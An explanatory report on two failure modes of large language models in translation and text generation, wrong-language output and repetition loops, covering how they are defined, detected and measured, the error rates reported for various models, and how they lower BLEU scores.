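# Wrong-language output and repetition loops in large language models: translation and text generation

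## What are off-target output and repetition loops?

Off-target output and repetition loops are two errors that large language models make when they translate or write. A large language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next; ChatGPT and other chatbots run on these models. Off-target output is text wholly or partly in a language other than the one the user or the task requires. A repetition loop occurs when the model keeps repeating the same stretch of text, often until it reaches a length limit.

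Suppose someone asks for a German translation of "The bridge will stay closed until Friday because of the storm." A correct answer and one invented example of each error might look like this:

| | Output |
|---|---|
| Correct | Die Brücke bleibt wegen des Sturms bis Freitag gesperrt. |
| Off-target | The bridge will stay closed until Friday because of the storm. |
| Loop | Die Brücke bleibt wegen des Sturms bis Freitag gesperrt, bis Freitag gesperrt, bis Freitag gesperrt, bis Freitag … |

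The off-target answer is in flawless English, but the reader needs German. The loop starts as a correct translation and goes wrong only because it doesn't stop. Neither failure necessarily means that the model doesn't know German. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) looked at ChatGPT's worst translations, many of them off-target, and found that sampling again fixed the vast majority.

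### How a model writes

A model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character. At each step the model takes in everything so far, its own output included, and computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / t)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, and t is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can change. Suppose the model is about to begin the German translation and has only three candidates for the first token: "Die" with a logit of 4, "The" with 3 and "Das" with 1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. Lowering the temperature makes the most likely token even more likely, so at 0.5 the probabilities are about 88%, 12% and 0.2%.

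Decoding is the rule that picks a token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, here "Die". Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, and at a temperature of 1 roughly one run in four would open with "The". Top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely tokens, so k = 2 excludes "Das". Top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.7 that set contains only "Die", while with p = 0.9 it also includes "The". Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proposed top-p sampling, which they called nucleus sampling, because the number of reasonable next words can range from one to hundreds and no fixed k suits every case. Many translation systems instead use beam search, which extends several partial outputs in parallel and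 returns the one with the highest overall probability.

People often combine temperature, top-k and top-p sampling. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ran Google's Gemma 4 models at their default temperature of 0.7 with k = 64 and p = 0.95.

Each token the model produces becomes part of the context for the next one, so both errors can continue once they start. After "The", the most likely next token is probably "bridge", not a German word. After "bis Freitag gesperrt, bis Freitag", it is probably "gesperrt". Generation stops when the model produces a special end token or reaches the length limit, and a model in a loop tends not to produce the end token.

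*Mitigating the Language Mismatch and Repetition Issues in LLM-based Machine Translation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a prompt template in which a line beginning "English:" holds the source sentence and a line beginning "German:" is left empty for the model to fill. With nothing else in the prompt, this is zero-shot prompting. Few-shot prompting puts one or more finished translations above these lines in the same layout. "Zero-shot" also has an older meaning in translation research, where a zero-shot pair is two languages that the system never saw together in training, such as French and German in a system that learned only from texts paired with English.

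A bare template like this suits a base model, which has only learnt to continue text. An instruction-tuned model is further trained on requests and good answers, so a user can just ask it for a translation. Training leads reasoning models to write long working before they answer, which gives loops more chances to start.

Some remedies change components inside the model. The model computes the logits through a stack of layers. It holds a long list of numbers for each position in the text, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. Attention heads move information from one position to another, while neurons respond to patterns at a single position. LLaMA2-7B, the model that Wang and colleagues mainly studied, has 32 layers of 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in all. Models have far more neurons than heads. Lazaridis and colleagues count 430,080 neurons in Gemma 4 E4B, one of the smaller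 models in its family.

### Types of off-target output

*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) sorts wrong-language output by how much of the response it affects. A model asked a question in Arabic may answer entirely in English (full-response confusion), write some lines in Arabic and others in English (line-level), or insert single foreign words into an Arabic answer (word-level). The paper illustrates word-level confusion with the phrase "user 经验", in which the Chinese word means "experience". Models can also switch languages within a word. In *OLA*, Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and three open models on prompts that mix Korean and English. One answer spelled the name Schwarzenegger in Korean letters with the Latin letters "eneg" in the middle.

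The confusion point, the first position where the text moves into an unintended language, can be the first token or the five-hundredth. In tests by Oh and colleagues, when a model answered a mostly English question in Korean, it usually did so from the start and hardly ever switched back. Stray Japanese or Russian appeared within answers that were otherwise in the right language.

The error can also be sorted by the language that appears. *Improving Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation and Zero-Shot Translation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples from a system that should have translated French into German. In one, the system copied the French sentence unchanged. In the other, it wrote mostly English: "Les Member States have been consultedés and have approved this proposal." It kept a French article and put a French ending on an English verb.

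In older translation systems, nearly all off-target output is in English or the source language. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Off-Target Problem of Zero-Shot Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, found that 77% of their off-target cases were in English, the central language in their training data. *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) analysed twelve translation directions and found that only 1.1% of off-target cases were in neither English nor the source language, barely above the 0.81% error margin of the software that identified the languages.

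A model might also switch to a close relative of the target language, such as Danish when the user wants Norwegian, but there is less evidence for this. Chen and colleagues report that off-target rates are higher when two languages have more similar vocabularies. Switching between related languages could explain this, but so could copying a similar source text, and the finding alone does not show which language the output was in.

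The intruding language is less predictable in general-purpose models than in translation systems, and it can be unrelated to the prompt. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of tools for examining the Qwen models, gives examples of Chinese, Russian and Korean appearing in answers that should contain none of them. The models that Oh and colleagues tested leaned towards Korean rather than English when a prompt mixed the two.

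Output can only be off-target if there is a target language, and users often don't state one. Marchisio and colleagues separate cross-lingual requests, in which an English instruction names another output language, from monolingual ones, in which a question in Turkish, for example, implies an answer in Turkish. The target is harder to determine when a prompt mixes languages. Of 335 real Korean–English conversations that Oh and colleagues examined, only 45 named the language the user wanted. Someone who asks in Korean for a summary of an English article presumably wants Korean, but someone who asks in Korean for corrections to an English draft wants English. The researchers asked native speakers to judge such cases and kept only prompts on which at least two annotators agreed. Deciding which language is "wrong" in these cases therefore takes human judgement, though it is mostly not difficult.

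### Types of loop

Lazaridis and colleagues give the clearest classification, based on Gemma 4 models asked to produce long factual lists. In a tight loop, the model repeats a short phrase word for word. One model, listing the episodes of the television series *The Wire*, kept repeating "S1E6: The Detail ... no." In a soft loop, the model keeps the list format but starts giving the same answer for every entry. When the smallest model listed the 88 constellations, its first 47 entries were mostly right, but entries 48 to 88 all read "Volans", numbered correctly. A check for exactly repeated text could miss this because every line has a different number.

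This report uses "doom looping" as Lazaridis and colleagues do, for a longer cycle of failed self-correction. The model generates thousands of tokens about one uncertain fact, rewording it, rejecting it and starting over, not necessarily in the same words each time. One Gemma 4 model wrote that it was looping and would list the titles correctly, then kept looping. Liquid AI's July 2026 post *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* instead uses "doom loop" for a span that repeats until the context runs out, which Lazaridis and colleagues call a tight loop.

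One type of loop can turn into another. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, grouped a reasoning model's sentences by meaning and found that the model began to circle among the same few ideas before it repeated any wording. They also distinguish statement loops, which repeat sentences and occur mostly in reasoning models, from numerical loops, which repeat digits and occur in base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) describes two different loops from one small reasoning model. In one, the model repeated a single statement endlessly. In the other, it kept restarting an analysis, making the same mistake and reaching the same contradiction.

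### What does not count

Plenty of text mixes languages or repeats itself for good reason. Linguists call the natural mixing of languages code-switching, and it is not an error. For example, a Japanese writer may well use the English abbreviation "AI" in a Japanese sentence. A translation should normally leave product names, computer code and sometimes quoted phrases unchanged. Oh and colleagues accept names and technical terms that an answer carries over from the prompt.

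Repetition is just as often correct. Songs have refrains, and programs call the same command on line after line. The decimal expansion of 1/7 repeats 142857 forever, so even a cycle of digits may be the right answer, up to some length. In translation, repetition can be checked against the source. Guerreiro and colleagues treat a repeated phrase as a fault only if it occurs more often in the translation than any phrase does in the source.

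Two other translation errors look similar but need different remedies. One is added commentary, such as "Here is the revised draft:" before the draft. It can overlap with off-target output, as when ChatGPT replied in English that it could not translate an English sentence into Vietnamese. The other is omission, where part of the source is missing from the translation. A loop can cause omission by using up the space needed for the rest of the translation.

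The third is fluent text in the right language that has little or nothing to do with the source. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) gives the example of a German sentence about moving into rooms and opening the windows to admire the view, which was translated as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." Neither a language check nor a repetition check would catch this error.

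Off-target output and repetition loops can also occur together. Wang and colleagues found that LLaMA2-7B's loops were in the wrong language with zero-shot prompts, but when the prompt included one worked example, the loops that remained were in the right language.

### Where the names come from

These errors have several names because different groups of researchers encountered them separately. Translation researchers still use "off-target translation", the term Zhang and colleagues used in 2020 for their 100-language system, when they linked the problem to what others had described as a "missing ingredient" in such systems. Researchers working on open-ended text used "degeneration", after Holtzman and colleagues, who had GPT-2 Large continue a news story about unicorns and found that beam search repeated the name of a Mexican university. Degeneration covers bland and incoherent text as well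 as loops.

The term "hallucination" also came to cover loops. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) divides translations unrelated to their source into "detached" ones, which are fluent, and "oscillatory" ones, which contain repeated phrases. It leaves out source copying, which earlier work had discussed as hallucination. Guerreiro and colleagues applied these categories to large multilingual systems in 2023, but also counted off-target output among ChatGPT's hallucinations. An oscillatory hallucination is not quite a repetition loop, because it may end by itself, while repetition as Wang and colleagues define it continues to the end of the output. For example, "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia" is oscillatory but stops after one sentence.

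Marchisio and colleagues introduced the term "language confusion" in 2024 to distinguish the error from natural code-switching. Wang and colleagues used "language mismatch" the same year, and *Qwen-Scope* uses "unexpected code-switching". Newer terms for loops include "circular reasoning", from Duan and colleagues, and "verbatim looping", from *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026). *LoopGuard* (2026) keeps the older term "repetitive generation" but extends it to sequences that are highly similar but not identical, which includes at least some soft loops. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) groups off-target translation and "source-language hallucination" under language confusion. The term "source-language hallucination" comes from work on models that learn a task in one language and then perform it in another.

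## How are the errors detected, and how often do they occur?

Researchers have thousands of outputs to check, so they use software to flag errors and report the share of outputs flagged. That rate depends on the software's rules as well as on the model. In *TLPO*, Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026) scored the same four small open models under two rules. 97% of responses passed when English words were allowed in a Chinese, Arabic, Korean or Japanese answer, but only 63% passed when any English word counted as an error.

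### Detecting the wrong language

To detect wrong-language output, researchers run language identification software on each output and compare the most likely language with the one the task required. A common choice is fastText, a small open-source classifier that breaks a text into words and short runs of letters and estimates a probability for each language it covers. GlotLID works in much the same way but covers more than 1,600 languages, including many low-resource ones (those with little text available for training).

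A confidence threshold reduces false alarms. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, count a translation as wrong-language only if fastText gives another language a probability above 60%. A German translation that gets 55% for Dutch and 40% for German therefore passes. An output that is half German and half English may also pass, because fastText may not give either language more than 60%.

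The language of a short text is hard to identify because a few words give little evidence, and some words, such as "taxi", are the same in several languages. Marchisio and colleagues ran fastText on each line of an answer, which catches an English paragraph in an Arabic response, but they skipped lines of four words or fewer. They also left out prompts that a single word could answer, multiple-choice questions, and requests for lists, code or equations.

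The line check may also be less reliable for closely related languages. In the paper's results, GPT-4o passed it on 94% of Indonesian answers and on at least 97.5% in each of the 14 other languages. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Cohere's Command R also had their lowest scores in Indonesian. The paper doesn't explain why, but Indonesian and Malay are so similar that fastText may well have labelled some Indonesian text as Malay.

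Most language identifiers are also poor at finding a single foreign word in an otherwise correct sentence. MaskLID, a method for mixed text, first finds the dominant language, then hides the words and letter sequences that point to it and classifies what remains. Language models can label each word instead, but Marchisio and colleagues rejected this because earlier tests put its F1 score at only 79 to 86 out of 100. (F1 combines false alarms and missed cases in one number.)

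A simpler method is to check which script each character belongs to. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, also records its script, so a program can easily find a Chinese character in a Hebrew sentence. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, flag a response if it contains even one Chinese or Japanese character where the target language uses neither. Latin letters need more care because they can be legitimate, as in product names and other code-switching. The team therefore built a test set, FLORES-NO-LATIN, from sentences whose human reference translation has no Latin letters, and counted any Latin letter in the model's version as an error. This removes most of the ambiguity, but a human translator may spell a foreign name in Korean letters where a model reasonably keeps the original.

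Marchisio and colleagues check individual words in one of two ways, depending on the script. In Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Chinese answers, they look for words from an English dictionary, excluding capitalised entries, which are often names or abbreviations. In languages with Latin script, they look only for characters from other scripts, so "Die bridge bleibt gesperrt" would pass as German despite the English word "bridge". They describe such errors as rarer in Latin-script languages, but their check cannot measure how rare.

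Choo and colleagues also detect wrong-language text by its script, exempting web addresses, units of measurement, function names, emojis and words that start with a capital letter. They inspected 10,937 flagged cases and found nine false alarms. They add that missed cases are practically impossible because the script of every character is known. This holds only for text in the wrong script, so the detector would normally miss a Persian word in an Arabic answer because both languages use the Arabic script.

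### From flagged outputs to error rates

The measures in use have similar names but count different things. Suppose a model translates the earlier sentence about the closed bridge into German five times:

| | Output | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A | Die Brücke bleibt wegen des Sturms bis Freitag gesperrt. | None |
| B | The bridge will stay closed until Friday because of the storm. | Copied English |
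| C | Die Brücke bleibt wegen des Sturms bis Freitag gesperrt.<br>Explanation: this is the formal word. | English commentary on a second line |
| D | Die Brücke bleibt wegen des Sturms bis 星期五 gesperrt. | Chinese word for "Friday" |
| E | Die Brücke bleibt wegen des Sturms bis Freitag gesperrt, bis Freitag gesperrt, bis Freitag gesperrt, bis Freitag gesperrt, | Loop |

Assume that the software identifies every line correctly, that it labels C as German when it takes the whole text at once, and that a person checks the individual words. The measures then come out as follows:

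| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Language mismatch ratio | Outputs in the wrong language (B) | 1/5 = 20% |
| Language consistency rate | Outputs in the right language (A, C, D, E) | 4/5 = 80% |
| Line-level pass rate | Outputs with every line in German (A, D, E) | 3/5 = 60% |
| Word-level pass rate of Marchisio and colleagues | Outputs with no foreign word (A, E), out of those that passed the line check | 2/3 = 67% |
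| Word pass rate of Choo and colleagues | German words, out of all words | 44/62 = 71% |
| Response pass rate | Outputs with no foreign word at all (A, E) | 2/5 = 40% |
| Clean translation rate | Outputs with neither commentary nor the wrong language (A, D, E) | 3/5 = 60% |

The same five outputs score from 40% to 80%, depending on the measure. Choo and colleagues present their word pass rate as matching earlier definitions, but it divides by words, while the older measure divides by responses. Dividing by words makes serious errors look small. Before any extra training, their four models wrote 99.92% of words in an acceptable language, yet 3.3% of responses contained at least one error. Long outputs also count for more. For example, the loop in E adds nine correct German words to the toy set, and without them the word pass rate would be 66%.

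The word-level pass rate of Marchisio and colleagues has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out every response that failed the line check. Their example is a model that answers 99 of 100 Arabic prompts in English and one in Arabic. Its line-level pass rate (LPR) is 1%, but its word-level pass rate (WPR) is 100%, since the only response left is clean. They therefore combine the two in a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower value:

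2 × LPR × WPR / (LPR + WPR)

For the Arabic example this gives 2%, and for the toy set 63%.

The clean translation rate comes from Qian and Scherrer, who wanted to separate wrong-language output from added commentary. The rate is (N − |E ∪ W|) / N, where N is the number of translations, E is the set with commentary and W is the set in the wrong language. A translation with both faults counts once. They find commentary by searching for words such as "explanation", "indicate" and "analysis". Output D counts as clean even though it contains a Chinese word, and so does the repetition loop.

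### Detecting loops

The simplest check for loops counts how often each n-gram, or run of n words, occurs. In output E the three-word run "bis Freitag gesperrt" occurs four times, while no three-word run in the English source occurs twice. Open-ended writing has no source text to compare with, so detectors for it look for patterns typical of loops.

Lazaridis and colleagues use two rules to detect repetition loops. An output contains a tight loop if it ends with the same span of 5 to 40 tokens at least three times in a row. It contains a soft loop if at least four consecutive lines are identical, ignoring list numbers and differences in capitalization and spacing. The soft rule catches the constellation list that ended up repeating "Volans", as long as each entry is on its own line.

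To test these rules, the team had people judge 81 outputs without knowing the detector's results. The reviewers disagreed at first on 12 outputs, which a further judgement settled. In the final labels, 44 outputs were repetitive. The detector flagged 36 of these and wrongly flagged five others. Its precision, the share of flagged outputs that really were repetitive, was 36/41 = 0.878. Its recall, the share of repetitive outputs that it found, was 36/44 = 0.818.

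The detector's mistakes follow from its rules. Four of the five false alarms occurred because it compared lines that were empty after the clean-up and so looked identical, and the fifth was triggered by a long row of separator characters. All eight missed cases were long blocks that either had more than 40 tokens per cycle or changed slightly from one cycle to the next. The detector also misses much doom looping because the wording keeps changing, so its counts understate how often a model fails to finish.

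Lazaridis and colleagues ran a second detector on the same 81 outputs. It comes from Antidoom, Liquid AI's method for training models not to loop, and looks for repeated spans. Of the 27 outputs it flagged, 26 were repetitive, but it found only 59% of the repetitive outputs, mostly because it missed collapsed lists. However, on the small model Qwen3.5-4B's answers to 400 other prompts, the Antidoom detector flagged 181 and Lazaridis and colleagues' detector flagged 74. Nobody labelled those answers by hand, so it is unclear which count is more accurate.

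In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) count a loop when a span of 4 to 400 tokens, anywhere in the output, occurs at least five times in a row and the repetitions fill at least 60 tokens. This catches some long cycles that the Gemma detector misses, but it needs more repetitions. If a tokenizer splits "bis Freitag gesperrt," into five tokens, output E is a tight loop under Lazaridis and colleagues' definition but not yet a loop under Chen and Wang's.

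None of these rules distinguishes requested repetition from an error, so they count a correct answer to a request for the same sentence 20 times as a loop. Evaluators have to keep such prompts out of the test or read the flagged answers.

### How often models use the wrong language

The Language Confusion Benchmark (Marchisio et al., 2024) covers 15 languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese. It has 2,600 monolingual prompts and 4,500 cross-lingual ones, which ask in English for an answer in one of the other 14 languages. Most prompts are short and come from existing collections, but annotators also wrote a set of complex ones with a median length of 159 words. The models generated at most 100 tokens per answer, with a temperature of 0.3 and top-p of 0.75.

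The table gives line-level pass rates, averaged over languages:

| Model | Monolingual | Cross-lingual | Cross-lingual, complex prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Instruct | 48.3% | 38.4% | 25.7% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 46.0% | 30.3% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 99.0% | 81.4% | 67.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 73.0% | 69.0% | 49.9% |
| Mistral Large | 69.9% | 58.2% | 50.5% |
| Command R | 98.6% | 68.1% | 39.0% |
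| Command R+ Refresh | 99.3% | 95.4% | 89.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99.1% | 89.8% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 99.3% | 90.3% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 92.4% | 82.1% |

Pass rates differ widely between languages. Llama 3 scored 98% on Spanish prompts and 0% on Korean ones, which it mostly answered in English. The monolingual average also includes English, which Llama 3 got right every time. Without English, its average would drop from 46% to about 42%. Its successor, Llama 3.1, scored 100% on Korean prompts in the monolingual part but only 51.5% when asked in English to answer in Korean. The gain on monolingual Korean prompts shows how quickly such figures can go out of date.

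Single foreign words were less common than whole lines in the wrong language. In the languages with non-Latin scripts, every model had a monolingual word-level pass rate of at least 93% except Mixtral, which had 73.7%. These results call for some caution because Cohere makes both the benchmark and the Command models, and its Command R+ Refresh had the best cross-lingual score. Cohere has published the test data, so others can repeat the measurement.

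Choo and colleagues ran four newer small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, Ministral 8B and Gemma 3 4B) on the benchmark's Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese prompts, using their own script check. When the check allowed English, the average response pass rate was 96.1% on monolingual prompts and 93.7% on cross-lingual ones. When it didn't, the rates fell to 83.5% and 43.9%. An English prompt probably leads the model to use English terms in its answer, and some of those terms are harmless. The true error rate therefore presumably lies between the rates implied by the two versions of the check.

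Zhang and colleagues avoided the benchmark. Some of its prompts, they found, call for legitimate code-switching, and its language detector sometimes makes mistakes. They used FLORES-NO-LATIN instead, with translations from English into languages such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai. For commercial models of 2025 they report these shares of responses with at least one stray character:

| Model | Chinese or Japanese characters | Latin letters |
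|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00% | 0.35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04% | 0.50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.07% | 0.82% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.57% | 0.67% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.04% | 1.06% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.04% | 1.24% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.14% | 0.57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.67% | 1.06% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.14% | 0.99% |
| GLM-4.5-air | 0.14% | 1.31% |
| Grok 4 | 0.18% | 1.21% |
| Doubao 1.6 | 0.99% | 1.74% |
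| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.92% | 4.68% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 2.27% | 5.07% |

The rates are low for most models, and small differences mean little. A rate of 0.04% is about one response in 2,500, so a single response may separate Gemini 2.5 Pro from Claude Sonnet 4 in the first column. The Qwen models clearly do worse, and the paper comes from Alibaba's Qwen team, which had no reason to exaggerate its models' errors. Newer or larger models were not always better. DeepSeek-V3.1 had more stray characters of both kinds than the earlier DeepSeek-V3-0324, and Qwen3-235B had more than Qwen3-30B.

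Small open models made more errors on the same test. Qwen3-8B put Latin letters into 12.1% of its translations and Chinese or Japanese characters into 4.5%. The rates were 8.4% and 3.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only 1.0% and 0.2% for Gemma 3 12B. Reasoning models make this error too. Chinese or Japanese characters appeared in 1.5% of Qwen3-8B's responses to programming problems stated in Arabic or Hebrew, and in 0.38% of responses from GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model. These rates were measured before the team added its decoding filter, the Language Confusion Gate.

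Qian and Scherrer tested 22 language pairs with 3,000 sentences each, among them low-resource cases such as Khmer to English and English to Tamil. Every model here received a prompt that asked for the translation and nothing else:

| Model | Wrong language | Added commentary |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, chat mode | 0.37% | 2.86% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, reasoning mode | 1.90% | 4.29% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.46% | 2.79% |
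| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.68% | 2.62% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.52% | 2.78% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.03% | 3.30% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4.10% | 7.21% |
| T5Gemma | 14.23% | 4.11% |

Reasoning was associated with more wrong-language output in DeepSeek and slightly less in Qwen3, so these figures don't show a general effect. The commentary column probably includes false alarms, since a correct English translation can easily contain the word "analysis" and no model's rate fell below 2.6% with any prompt.

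Commentary can also distort the wrong-language rate. With a prompt that only labelled the source and target lines, Gemma 3 27B added commentary to 97% of its translations, and FastText classified 31.82% as being in the wrong language. The published percentages imply that, to within rounding, all of those wrong-language outputs also contained commentary, so FastText was probably responding at least in part to the English explanations. The rate also equals 7/22, and the test had 22 equally large language pairs, which suggests that FastText flagged all the translations in seven pairs rather than scattered translations across many pairs. A researcher who measured only wrong-language output would have wrongly concluded that Gemma often made this error, when it rarely did.

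These tables only cover models up to 2025. The leading models of late 2026 may well do better, but the change from DeepSeek-V3-0324 to DeepSeek-V3.1 is a reason not to assume so.

### How often models get stuck in loops

Loop rates depend heavily on the kind of text the model is writing. Chen and Wang compared prose with structured output such as JSON (a data format made of labelled fields), tables, logs, lists and dialogue. They ran each model with its developer's recommended settings and stopped generation at 3,000 tokens. Qwen3-4B looped in none of its prose answers and 21% of its structured ones, while Llama 3.1 8B looped in 7% of its prose answers and 16% of its structured ones. Loops may start more easily in structured text because it repeats the same punctuation and field names on every line.

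Some loops stop before the output reaches the length limit. Chen and Wang also counted the structured outputs in which a loop continued to that limit. Out of 360 outputs per model on identical prompts, there were 119 for Phi-4-mini (33%), 86 for Qwen3-8B, 59 for Qwen3-4B, 54 for Llama 3.1 8B and one for Gemma 2 9B (0.3%). For two of the models, they also report the share of all generated tokens that lie inside loops, which was 12.4% for Qwen3-4B and 16.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. This is roughly the share of computing time that the loops waste.

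Long factual lists can trigger loops even more reliably. The highest rate that Lazaridis and colleagues found was seven loops in eight runs, when the smallest Gemma 4 model listed the 88 constellations with its reasoning mode off. The largest, Gemma 4 31B, looped in five of eight runs when it listed the episodes of *The Wire* with reasoning on, and in none with reasoning off. The researchers searched for prompts that cause trouble, however, so these are worst cases. Their first test set also included easy lists, such as the noble gases, and across all eight prompts, four models and both modes the unedited models looped in 51 of 512 runs, or 10%. (The team went on to edit the models' weights to reduce the loops.)

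In a later test, the same models looped in 46 of 256 runs on reworded versions of four troublesome prompts, but in none of 128 runs when they listed the 50 US states or the 118 chemical elements. List length alone doesn't explain the looping, because the element list is longer than the constellation list. Models probably know the elements better, which would fit the researchers' suspicion that uncertainty about facts plays a part.

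### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

The 21% rate for loops and the 0.67% rate for stray Latin letters don't show that loops are the bigger problem, because they were measured under different conditions. The first comes from a small open model on prompts that encourage loops, and the second from a commercial model that translated ordinary sentences. None of these studies drew a random sample of what people ask chatbots, so none of the rates measures how often a typical user encounters either error.

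Measured error rates also depend on output length. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a wrong-language token at each step would make an error in about 1% of its 100-token answers and about 10% of its 1,000-token answers. The Language Confusion Benchmark stops at 100 tokens, so it misses any later switch to the wrong language. The loop tests allow 1,536 tokens for Gemma 4 and 3,000 for the models of Chen and Wang, so only the second limit is long enough to detect a loop that starts at token 2,000.

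Sampling settings can greatly change the error rate. With the recommended settings, Llama 3.1 8B looped until it reached the output limit in 54 of 360 structured outputs. It never did so at a temperature of 1 with no top-p cut-off. Qian and Scherrer translated at a temperature of 0, while the Gemma 4 tests used 0.7.

Comparisons within one table are safer because the prompts and detector stay the same, but they can still be biased. Marchisio and colleagues point out that their 100-token limit can favour some models. A model whose tokenizer splits Korean into more tokens writes less Korean before the cut-off, so it has fewer chances to make a mistake. A model that gives shorter answers has the same advantage.

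## How much do the errors lower translation scores?

The drop depends on how the score is calculated. Scores that count the words an output shares with a human translation fall almost to zero when the output is in the wrong language. Scores from a neural network may hardly change, and some cannot detect the wrong language at all.

### What the scores measure

BLEU compares an output with a reference, which is a translation written by a person. It uses the shares of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference:

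BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the output that match the reference, p₂ the share of two-word sequences, and so on. Each sequence counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference, so extra repeats of a correct phrase add no matches. BP lowers the score of an output that is shorter than the reference. Papers usually multiply the result by 100.

With the correct German sentence about the bridge as the reference, the English copy matches only the full stop, so p₂, p₃ and p₄ are zero and so is BLEU. The loop in output E has 22 words and punctuation marks, nine of which match. Its four shares are 9/22, 8/21, 7/20 and 6/19, which gives a BLEU of about 36. If the loop continued to 400 words and marks, the number of matches would stay the same and BLEU would fall to about 2.

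For a whole test set, researchers normally add up the matches and totals over all outputs before calculating the shares. A loop that runs to the length limit therefore affects the score more than an output of normal length.

A related score, chrF, counts sequences of characters instead of words. An output with "Brücken" still gets partial credit where the reference has "Brücke".

Neural scores predict human ratings. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) explains that COMET uses a multilingual language model to turn the source, the output and the reference into lists of numbers, and a second, small network predicts a quality score from them. CometKiwi is a version of COMET that works without the reference, an approach called quality estimation. xCOMET also marks the stretches of text it identifies as errors and grades them as minor, major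 or critical.

Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) describe Google's MetricX in *MetricX-24*. The metric predicts the amount of error in a translation, so a lower score is better. The researchers trained it on two kinds of human rating from past translation competitions, an overall mark from 0 to 100 and an error score from 0 to 25 based on mistakes that professional raters marked in the text.

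| Score | What it compares the output with | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Word sequences in the reference | 0 to 100 |
| chrF | Character sequences in the reference | 0 to 100 |
| COMET | Source and reference | 0 to 1 |
| CometKiwi | Source | 0 to 1 |
| xCOMET | Source, reference or both | 0 to 1 |
| MetricX | Source, reference or both | 0 to 25, lower is better |

Some papers multiply COMET and xCOMET by 100, or put a minus sign before MetricX so that higher is better.

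### The cost in BLEU

To measure how much each error lowers translation scores, Wang and colleagues grouped translations by error and scored each group separately. They ran LLaMA2-7B on test data from WMT23, the 2023 round of a yearly translation competition, between English and German and between English and Chinese. With a zero-shot prompt, the model translated 557 texts from English to German, 549 from German to English, 2,074 from English to Chinese and 1,976 from Chinese to English. In the one-shot runs, it translated each text five or six times, with a different worked example each time.

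The team identified languages with the Polyglot software. A loop counted only if it ran to the 400-token limit. Generation stopped at the first line break, so a loop that put each repetition on a new line would not have counted. The "regular" group below contains the outputs with neither error.

| Prompt and error | Direction | Share of outputs with the error | BLEU, all outputs | BLEU, outputs with the error | BLEU, regular outputs |
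|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, wrong language | English to German | 45.24% | 12.61 | 1.65 | 21.86 |
| | English to Chinese | 32.69% | 16.34 | 3.13 | 25.29 |
| | Chinese to English | 4.86% | 17.13 | 8.77 | 17.60 |
| | German to English | 2.19% | 35.34 | 23.23 | 35.66 |
| One-shot, loop | English to German | 1.41% | 24.97 | 12.64 | 25.86 |
| | English to Chinese | 1.46% | 27.78 | 2.08 | 29.47 |
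| | Chinese to English | 0.35% | 18.87 | 2.13 | 19.06 |
| | German to English | 0.18% | 36.54 | 6.10 | 36.71 |

Wrong-language output was common when the model translated out of English, and it lowered scores substantially. From English to German, it affected 252 of the 557 translations, and BLEU for all outputs was 42% lower than for the regular outputs alone. For translation into English, the difference was less than half a BLEU point.

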